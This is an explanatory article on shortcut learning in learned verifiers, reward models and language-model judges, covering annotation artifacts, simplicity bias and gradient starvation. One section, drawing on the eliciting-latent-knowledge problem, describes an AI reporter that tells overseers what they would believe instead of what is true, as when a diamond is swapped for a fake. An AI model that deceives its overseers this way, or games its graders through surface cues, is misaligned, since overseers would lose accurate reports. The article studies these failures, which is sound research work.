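# Shortcut learning in learned verifiers and judges

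## What are learned verifiers and judges, and what is a shortcut?

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether an output, usually a text written by a language model, has some property. The property might be that a mathematical answer is correct, that a step in a proof follows from the earlier ones, or that a reply helps the person who asked. Developers use learned verifiers to pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data, grade systems on benchmarks, and supply the reward signal from which other models learn. They do so because human graders are slow and expensive, and because nobody can write down an exact test for many properties. Where an exact test exists, an ordinary program can run it; for example, a script can compare two integers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a program's result, which is checked, from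 a learned verifier's, which is predicted.

A learned verifier bases its predictions on patterns in data, and those patterns may not involve the *intended property*, which is what the verifier should check. Texts also contain *surface cues*, such as a stock phrase, a layout or a certain length, that a model can detect without checking that property. If correct answers in the training data tend to contain a particular phrase, a verifier can do well by looking for that phrase, and a rule like this is called a shortcut.

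### Four kinds of verifier

A *preference reward model* takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$, with higher meaning better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a score. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which reply a human labeller or another model preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first reply wins:

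$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs of a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$:

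$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by the same margin. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another reply to the same prompt. The formula also does not include the reason for the preference. If one labeller chose the longer reply because it was more accurate, and another chose the longer reply because it looked thorough, the loss is calculated the same way for both pairs.

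A *process reward model* takes a problem and a chain of reasoning split into steps, and returns a score for each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built an influential early one at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their labellers marked individual steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The trained model predicts the probability that each step is correct, at the end of that step, and the product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, while a single step at 0.1 keeps the total at or below 0.1 whatever the other steps score. For comparison, the team also trained an *outcome reward model*, which predicts only whether a solution is correct as a whole, using labels that came mostly from an automatic check of the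 final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats the correctness of the steps and the correctness of the final answer as separate properties, and calls for a step-level score alongside any figure for final answers.

A *reference-based judge* checks whether a response agrees with a known correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write it as a function $J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$ of the question $q$, the reference answer $a^*$ and the response $o$. In training, YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0.

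The same answer can come as a fraction, a decimal or a sentence, so string matching can reject correct answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on 2,000 responses, half of them correct, with human-checked labels. A rule-based program called math-verify judged 67% of them correctly, while the best language model in the comparison, gpt-oss-120b, judged 96% correctly. On a harder set of 1,000 responses, chosen because five strong models had split three to two over them, gpt-oss-120b scored 88% and GPT-4o 73%. About 71% of the responses in the harder set are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored within two points of GPT-4o.

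The last kind, the *prompted judge*, needs no training for the task. It takes written instructions and one or more outputs, and returns a verdict in words, a letter or a grade. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. The prompt instructs the model to weigh the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of two replies, give a short explanation, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the order of the replies, their length and the names of the assistants, which are surface cues that the prompt's writers were worried about.

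The last two kinds overlap. A general-purpose model becomes a reference-based judge when its prompt includes the reference answer, and Zhao and colleagues tested such models alongside specially trained ones. The term "language-model judge" covers both.

To train another model, called the *policy*, on a verifier's scores, developers have the policy write answers to many prompts and the verifier score them. They then adjust the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. They commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy is trained to maximise the average of the verifier's score $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from the starting model's.

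### When a rule counts as a shortcut

The standard definition of a shortcut predates language-model judges. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on data like the training data but fail on data that differs systematically from it. Such a systematic difference is called a *distribution shift*.

Their toy case is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple fully connected network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance once position no longer tracked the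 label. People assume the task is about shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over position, so the network could not have learned from it which rule its makers intended.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies the definition to reward models. A reward model has learned a shortcut if it ranks far fewer pairs correctly once the cue is no longer correlated with the preferred reply, while the features relevant to the intended property keep the same distribution. Without the second condition, a fall in accuracy might only mean that the new questions were harder.

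The definition fits a prompted judge less neatly. The judge has no set of graded examples that counts as training data for its task, only the huge mixture of text and feedback used to train the underlying model. "Data like the training data" must then mean something vaguer, such as the outputs people ordinarily use and test the judge on.

A shortcut is also different from memorising. A model that memorises its training examples fails on new examples from the same source. This is overfitting, and developers can detect it by testing the model on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. A model that relies on a shortcut passes this test, because it uses an artifact that many examples share, including the held-out ones. Real benchmarks contain such artifacts. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a benchmark for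 reward models, the preferred answers have a different format from the rejected ones.

Memorisation and shortcut learning can look alike in practice. Wu and colleagues observe that a model which had purely memorised a benchmark could score 100% on the original items and 0% on altered versions, so a sharp drop after rewriting could come from either failure. Testing on new, unaltered items of the same kind would distinguish them, because a model that had only memorised the benchmark would fail while one using a shortcut would still succeed.

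### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 graded answers, 500 correct and 500 incorrect. The phrase "let me double-check" occurs in 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains the phrase and rejects the rest.

On these answers, or on new ones from the same source, it accepts 450 of the correct answers and rejects 450 of the incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 90%. It makes 50 false positives (incorrect answers that it accepts) and 50 false negatives (correct answers that it rejects). More generally, if the phrase occurs in a share $p$ of the correct answers and a share $q$ of the incorrect ones, and half of the answers are correct, then

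$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q).$$

By comparison, a second verifier might work through the answers and judge nine in ten correctly, with its mistakes spread evenly over answers with and without the phrase.

| Test data | Correct answers with the phrase | Incorrect answers with the phrase | Accuracy, phrase only | Accuracy, checks nine in ten properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
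| Like the training data | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Phrase and correctness independent | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% | 90% |
| Association reversed | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 10% | 90% |

The formula gives 50% whenever $p = q$, so the result in the middle row does not depend on how common the phrase is. The kind of error does change. If every answer contains the phrase, the verifier accepts all 1,000, and the 500 incorrect answers are all false positives.

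The bottom row is the most informative because 10% is far below the 50% that a verifier would score if it had learned nothing. To score that low, the verifier must be following a cue that now points to the wrong answer. *Spawrious* (2023), an image-classification benchmark, uses reversed correlations to measure how much harm a cue can do.

In the top row, the two verifiers have the same accuracy and the same numbers of false positives and false negatives, so these results can't distinguish them. More test data of the same kind would only make the 90% estimate more precise for both. Balancing correct and incorrect answers wouldn't help either, because the example already has equal numbers of each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model can reach high held-out accuracy from spurious cues alone and then do arbitrarily badly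 on other data, depending on how predictive the cues still are there. Similarly, the 96% on VerifyBench doesn't by itself show which features of a response the judge was using.

The difference shows up in 100 of the original 1,000 answers: the 50 correct answers without the phrase and the 50 incorrect answers with it. The phrase-only verifier gets all 100 wrong, while the other verifier gets about 90 right. But a tester must already suspect the phrase to know to check these answers separately.

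### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

The data are the same for both verifiers in the example, and in those data the phrase strongly predicts whether an answer is correct. The odds that an answer is correct are 9 to 1 with the phrase and 1 to 9 without it, an odds ratio of 81. Only one of the verifiers uses the phrase. A model's actual use of a cue is called *reliance*. Counting how often cues and labels occur together cannot show whether a model relies on a cue.

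*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a trained model may not rely on a cue even when the cue predicts the label in its training data. The paper studies MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in this dataset (odds ratio 2.86), but Ravuru and Srivastava note that this does not show whether a model trained on the data relies on the word. To test that, they had a language model remove the cues from the sentences without changing their meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Nine of ten cues passed this test for BERT, an older language model, and six passed for its successor RoBERTa. Both were trained on the same data, but RoBERTa had not learned to use the contradiction cues that BERT relied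 on. In sentiment classification, the same procedure found no cues in use.

One can also test for a shortcut by adding the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) defines a score for this. It starts with an input that lacks the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue's class. The score is the probability the model gives to that class after the cue is added. If "let me double-check" were inserted into incorrect answers that the phrase-only verifier had rejected, it would accept all of them, for a score of 1. A verifier that ignored the phrase would still reject them.

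Even when a model is proven to rely on a feature, someone must still judge whether it should. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with another food does not change the sentiment. In a suitably balanced dataset, "isn't" predicts nothing by itself, but adding it to a sentence reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics. For verifiers, the hard cases are features like length. A reward model that prefers longer replies may be rewarding padding or the additional information that longer replies often contain, and the correlation between length and score is the same in both cases.

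## How do surface cues get into the training labels?

A surface cue can come to predict a label in several ways. The people who write the examples have habits, which can differ from one label to another. Developers may produce the good examples by one process and the bad ones by another. Another model may supply the labels, or the labellers may like the cue. Researchers first measured these effects around 2018, on tasks simpler than grading a chatbot's replies.

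### Habits of the people who write the examples

MNLI, described earlier, is a dataset for natural language inference. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should be nearly useless for predicting it.

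Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, whose premises come from a wider range of texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

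The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a contradiction, many of them used "nobody", "never" or "nothing". For a neutral sentence they added a reason or a purpose, and for an entailed one they replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions probably encouraged these habits. The worked example had the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Length also became a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

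All of these labels can be right. A sentence with "nobody" that a worker wrote as a contradiction usually does contradict its premise, but the dataset has too few sentences that contain "nobody" and follow from their premise. Rechecking the labels therefore wouldn't remove the cue, and throwing out the easy examples may not either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, making it a new cue that a sentence is not a contradiction.

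Examples written by language models also contain surface cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on three datasets written by language models, and the hypothesis alone again predicted the label. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar cues.

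### Good and bad examples from different processes

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but there were also gains on some automatically built datasets.

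One of these, FN+, shows how the construction can leak the label. Its entailed sentences replace a word with a paraphrase that people had approved, while its other sentences use a word that people had rejected as a paraphrase, which often makes them ungrammatical. For example, "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the system creations", which a reader can reject without seeing the original. The gain on FN+ was small, from 57.5% to 61.1%. The classifier gained nothing on another dataset, DPR, where both the true and the false hypotheses replace a pronoun with one of two nouns. Still, Poliak and colleagues found no general rule linking the method of construction to the size of the gain.

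The FEVER dataset is closer to learned verifiers, because its task is fact-checking. A model receives a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The leading system with access to the evidence scored only 8 points higher. The annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 88% of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims.

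BERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia, so it might have identified false claims using facts learned there. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so world knowledge explains only a little of the result.

They then wrote new claims and new evidence so that every claim appeared once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. Any rule that uses only the claim therefore scores 50%. Three systems that received the evidence scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, but between 56% and 59% on the new pairs. The new pairs were answerable, since two people who labelled a sample of them agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

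### What a partial-input test can show

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a classifier that succeeds with half of the input missing proves that the dataset contains a cue, but not that a model with the full input relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of such reliance by splitting the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. A strong model with access to both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the model relied on the cue, but the hard examples may be harder for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues' test is more convincing because it pairs the same claim with different evidence.

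A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of each input can't predict the labels. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some trivial patterns are visible only in the full input. For example, in a set of graded answers, every correct answer might use the same spelling convention as its question, British or American, and every incorrect answer might use the other one. If both conventions are equally common, neither the question nor the answer alone predicts the grade, but the two together predict it perfectly. A verifier could then score 100% by comparing the spelling, without checking whether any answer is correct.

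### Labels from other models, from conventions and from taste

Developers often train a judge on verdicts from a stronger model. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared judges trained on verdicts from GPT-4 and from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was more accurate on standard benchmarks but ranked GPT-4's own responses too highly. The training data also contained written feedback, so the experimenters trained judges on only the examples where the two teachers gave the same verdict. They concluded that both the verdicts and the feedback pass on the bias.

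A labelling convention can also create a cue. Some benchmarks test whether a model can find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked such labels on τ-bench by replaying the failed runs, and could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of them. For the rest, the label follows a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step almost always matches the label. On the failures with a verified step, the accuracy of position-based rules fell to near chance.

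Labellers' tastes can also affect the verdict itself in preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that annotators weigh correctness, helpfulness, safety, politeness and clarity together. SNLI workers wrote a sentence to fit a given label, whereas preference labellers start from two finished replies and may choose the longer one because it looks thorough, even though the shorter one is more accurate. That choice is wrong as a label of accuracy, and adding balanced examples from the same labeller will not correct it. For this reason, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with human preferences as a noisy target. Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search also found spurious correlations in the preference data of RewardBench 2.

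### Competency problems and the z test

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general standard for deciding which correlations should count as artifacts. It defines a competency problem as one in which no single simple feature, such as a word, carries any information about the label. If there are two labels, for example, each should apply to half of the examples that contain a given word. The paper argues that language understanding is such a problem because context can always change what a word contributes.

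They model human bias as selective rejection. A person draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever a certain word appears with label 0, the person discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Among examples with the word, all of those with label 1 survive, but only a share $1-r$ of those with label 0. The share with label 1 in the finished dataset is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

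The share is 67% if the person discards half of the examples with label 0, and 52.6% if they discard a tenth.

To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share $\hat{p}$ with the share $p_0$ expected without bias, given $n$ occurrences of the word:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples of a three-label task, and 55% of them have the same label. The excess over the one third expected by chance is 0.217 and the standard error is 0.0236, so $z$ is about 9.2. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold for $z$ at about 5, well below the value for this word. With only 100 occurrences, the same 55% would give a $z$ of 4.6, just under the threshold.

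As the dataset grows, the standard error shrinks but the bias stays the same. In the two-label case with a 52.6% share, $z$ is 0.5 after 100 occurrences and 5.3 after 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore reveals more artifacts, many of them weak correlations in common words. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

Models pick up these weaker correlations too. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI and, for each label, compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The label's probability was higher for the high-$z$ words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, which is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, although the model was also different. Single-word inputs are unnatural,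 as they acknowledge, so the same words may have less effect within a sentence.

Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, because their biases then partly cancel out. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those that come from following the same instructions. Editing examples after collection works only under certain conditions. According to Gardner and colleagues' analysis, the edits should change the correct label about half the time. When people edited examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in roughly this way, almost all the correlations between words and labels disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the correlations were about as common as before.

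### Which correlations are spurious?

By this standard, the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is an artifact. Eisenstein thinks this goes too far and contrasts "amazing" with "pizza", although a z test flags both words. In his toy model, a fraction $(1+\alpha)/2$ of pizza reviews are positive. With different reviewers, $\alpha$ could be negative, and a classifier that had learned to use "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would then do worse than chance. The link with "amazing" would fail in this way only if the word changed its meaning.

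It would also flag almost everything else. Even in Eisenstein's tiny grammar, every word is uninformative only if topic and sentiment are independent and exactly half of the sentences of each sentiment are negated. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and real text will hardly ever meet them all. So a high $z$ is only a reason to examine a word. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that, like "pizza", can be replaced without changing the correct label.

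*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) objects that this leaves out words such as "not", which do affect the right label. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" has still learned a shortcut. The model has to learn how such words combine with the rest of the sentence, rather than learn to ignore them.

A graded reply can be long because it is padded or because it contains more information. If most long replies in a dataset are long because they contain more information, length is fair evidence of quality, and a grader with no time to read would do better using it than guessing. But a verifier can read the reply, so it doesn't need to rely on length, which stops being useful evidence once replies grow longer for other reasons.

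Whether structure is a surface cue also depends on what the verifier is meant to check. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so they are fair evidence of helpfulness, but they don't show whether a sum is correct. If the verifier is meant to measure what users prefer, a preference for numbered lists in the labels isn't an error.

### When the labellers are fooled

Even careful labellers sometimes can't tell whether an output has the intended property. Suppose they grade 1,000 proofs and mark 50 flawed ones as correct because the errors are too subtle for them to notice. A verifier that always gives the true verdict will disagree with 5% of the labels, so it will fit the training data less well than one that learns to predict the labellers' verdicts, which can match every label.

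*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this argument at length. The example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the cameras will show, and a second component, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers after watching the video. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, answers according to what the system has inferred about the vault. Another, the *human simulator*, answers what a person would believe after watching the same video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, only the direct translator will report it. Whenever people make a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

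The authors think that developers can handle such mistakes, and suggest several ways:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than some alternative, so that arbitrary human choices cost the truthful reporter nothing.
- Train another AI system to point out how the person might be wrong, and drop the cases that then become doubtful.
- Find methods that need fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably do no harm.
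- Look for the few labels that do most to favour the human simulator, then recheck or discard them.

These remedies suit rare mistakes. If annotators share a taste for long or confident replies, it could affect a large part of a preference dataset, leaving no small set of outliers to remove.

A different objection is that a model doesn't necessarily learn the rule that best fits the labels. In the LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, one commenter argues that rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded output. On this view, imperfect grading doesn't have to produce a model that copies the grader. The objection is fair, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the model to learn the truthful rule either.

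Christiano and colleagues are more worried about the case where the labellers are right about every training example. The direct translator and the human simulator then give identical answers, so the labels fit both equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a small version of this problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The model had learned to give a prescribed answer, which was true in some contexts and false in others. A probe fitted only on contexts where the prescribed answer was true could not tell the true answer from the prescribed one, but probes also fitted on true labels from the other contexts recovered the true answer.

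For a verifier, the equivalent data would be outputs that fool ordinary labellers but whose real status someone knows. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person plan a deception in the vault and then label the result. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a very thorough observer, who would catch every trick a person could invent and miss those that only the AI system understands. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with the quality given as part of the input, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator in its training data.

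## Why does training favour the cue over the property?

A surface cue in the labels makes a shortcut possible, but a model can learn the intended property instead. RoBERTa relied on fewer cues than BERT after training on the same data, so the outcome depends on the model and the training procedure as well as the data. Several theories explain why training so often favours the cue. Their proofs cover small, idealised networks, and most supporting experiments use images or synthetic points, so applying the theories to verifiers built from language models is an extrapolation.

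### Many models fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. One example is a pipeline that could learn either the shape rule or the position rule in the task with stars and moons. Since accuracy doesn't distinguish such models, which one training returns depends on incidental details such as the random seed that sets the initial parameters.

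D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In each field they trained models that differed only in such details. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one behaviour. Even pipelines that were identical except for the random seed could produce models with different shortcuts.

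D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data conflict with the task. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those data had to use the ink. Identically trained models should all have the same defect in a structural failure, but their defects can vary in an underspecified pipeline.

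Learned verifiers can fail in both ways. If a confident tone fools the labellers, the best predictor of their labels uses tone, and the failure is structural. If the labels are right and the model can learn the property, the pipeline is underspecified. A developer could train the same reward model with several seeds and compare the results on pairs where the cue and the property disagree. Large differences would point to underspecification. If every seed gave the same shortcut, the cause would remain unclear, because training can consistently favour one of many rules that fit the data.

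### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, even if more complex ones fit as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. One of its datasets has two informative features. In the first, one class has the value 1 and the other −1, so a single threshold separates them. In the second, one class is in the middle and the other is on both sides, so separating them takes two thresholds. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly, and the remaining features are noise.

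For this dataset, Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer learns to use essentially only the simple feature. With $d$ input features, its weight on the simple feature is about $\sqrt{d}$ times its weight on the complex one, ignoring logarithms. The result holds even for very wide networks, so lack of capacity isn't the reason. The proof assumes that training changes only the first layer's weights and that the loss is the hinge loss, which reward models don't usually use.

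In experiments that went beyond their proof, the researchers trained several kinds of network on data with one simple feature and many complex ones. Along each complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect on the networks' predictions, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. When trained on data without the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

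Next, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while the complex features still predicted all of them. The networks kept using only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. A developer whose verifier scored 95% might well blame the missing 5% on labelling errors.

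Most proofs of simplicity bias assume that a single straight boundary can separate the classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) drops this assumption for two-layer networks with very small initial weights. Early in training, the neurons that matter line up along a few directions that depend on the data and not on the number of neurons, so a wide network behaves like a very small one.

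Tsoy and Konstantinov also studied data with an XOR-like pattern, where the label depends on whether two features agree. On this data, the bias grows stronger late in training. This part of the proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a certain way, which they checked by experiment. The result is relevant to verifiers because checking an answer against a question also involves comparing two things.

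#### Simple rules fill more of parameter space

The bias may arise because more parameter settings of a network produce simple rules than complex ones. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested each network on pictures where the cues pointed to different labels, to find out which cue it had learned. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied most on colour, and the order in which they favoured the cues was largely stable over ten random initialisations.

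They then measured how large a network had to be to learn each cue by itself. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters did not fully learn orientation. This ranking closely matched the order in which the networks adopted the cues.

Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that already relied on shape, size or orientation, randomly shifted their parameters, and retrained them. With larger shifts, the retrained networks increasingly relied on colour. Networks that began by relying on colour still did so even after large shifts, so the region of parameter space that leads to colour is much wider than the regions that lead to the other cues.

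In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the same effect on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ such functions. They drew a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up exponentially more often than complex ones. Even in a network they set up with a weaker bias towards simplicity, they estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

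Mingard and colleagues found that training networks of this small size produces each function roughly as often as random draws predict. Their results also show why developers can't simply remove the bias toward simple functions. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, $2^{64}$ functions still fit, and a learner that picked among them without bias would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Simplicity bias helps when the right rule is simple but does harm when a simple wrong rule fits the training data.

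The stable ordering in these experiments seems to conflict with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that the random seed can determine which rule a model relies on. Both can be true if the seed matters mainly among rules of similar difficulty. Colour took far fewer parameters than orientation, so the models relied on colour every time. Two stock phrases that predict correctness equally well might differ so little in difficulty that the seed would determine which one a model relies on.

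### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can also slow the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed it for networks trained with the logistic loss.

Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which a model's score favours the right label. The logistic loss on that example is $\ell = -\log \sigma(m)$, the same as for preference reward models, where $m$ is the chosen reply's lead over the rejected one. The size of its slope is

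$$\left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope determines how strongly the example affects the next parameter update. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, the example's weight is 0.5. It is 0.119 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4.

Suppose every chosen reply contains a certain phrase and no rejected reply does. Once the model has learned to give the phrase 4 points, each pair has about 3.6% of its original weight. The chosen replies may also be more accurate, but learning to recognise accuracy would now reduce the loss very little. The model could still learn it, but far more slowly.

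Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the two classes form curved shapes. If the shapes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units uses both axes. Shifting them slightly to leave a narrow gap makes the network use only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in binary classification with two features that occur in the same examples, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, which is a suitable approximation for very wide networks whose parameters barely change during training. They also ran experiments outside this setting, and argue that the effect can be useful because ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting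 if the dominant feature remains reliable on new data.

### Predictivity and availability

A phrase may be easy to learn because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to detect, and it is hard to tell which in real data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied these two properties independently. A feature's *predictivity* is the share of examples in which it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is how easily the model can extract it from the input.

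In Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, two hidden numbers determine each input, one representing the intended property and the other the cue. The property predicts the right label 90% of the time. To make the cue more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input by a constant, which made it more prominent without changing how often it was right. A network could rely more on the cue than on the property even when the cue predicted the label less well. In one such setting, the cue was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as prominent.

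Some use of the cue is sensible here, since neither feature is perfect and the two together predict better than either alone. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves a trade-off which implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier, and counted reliance on the cue as bias only when it exceeded that classifier's. Linear models showed little bias. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias, and deeper networks had more.

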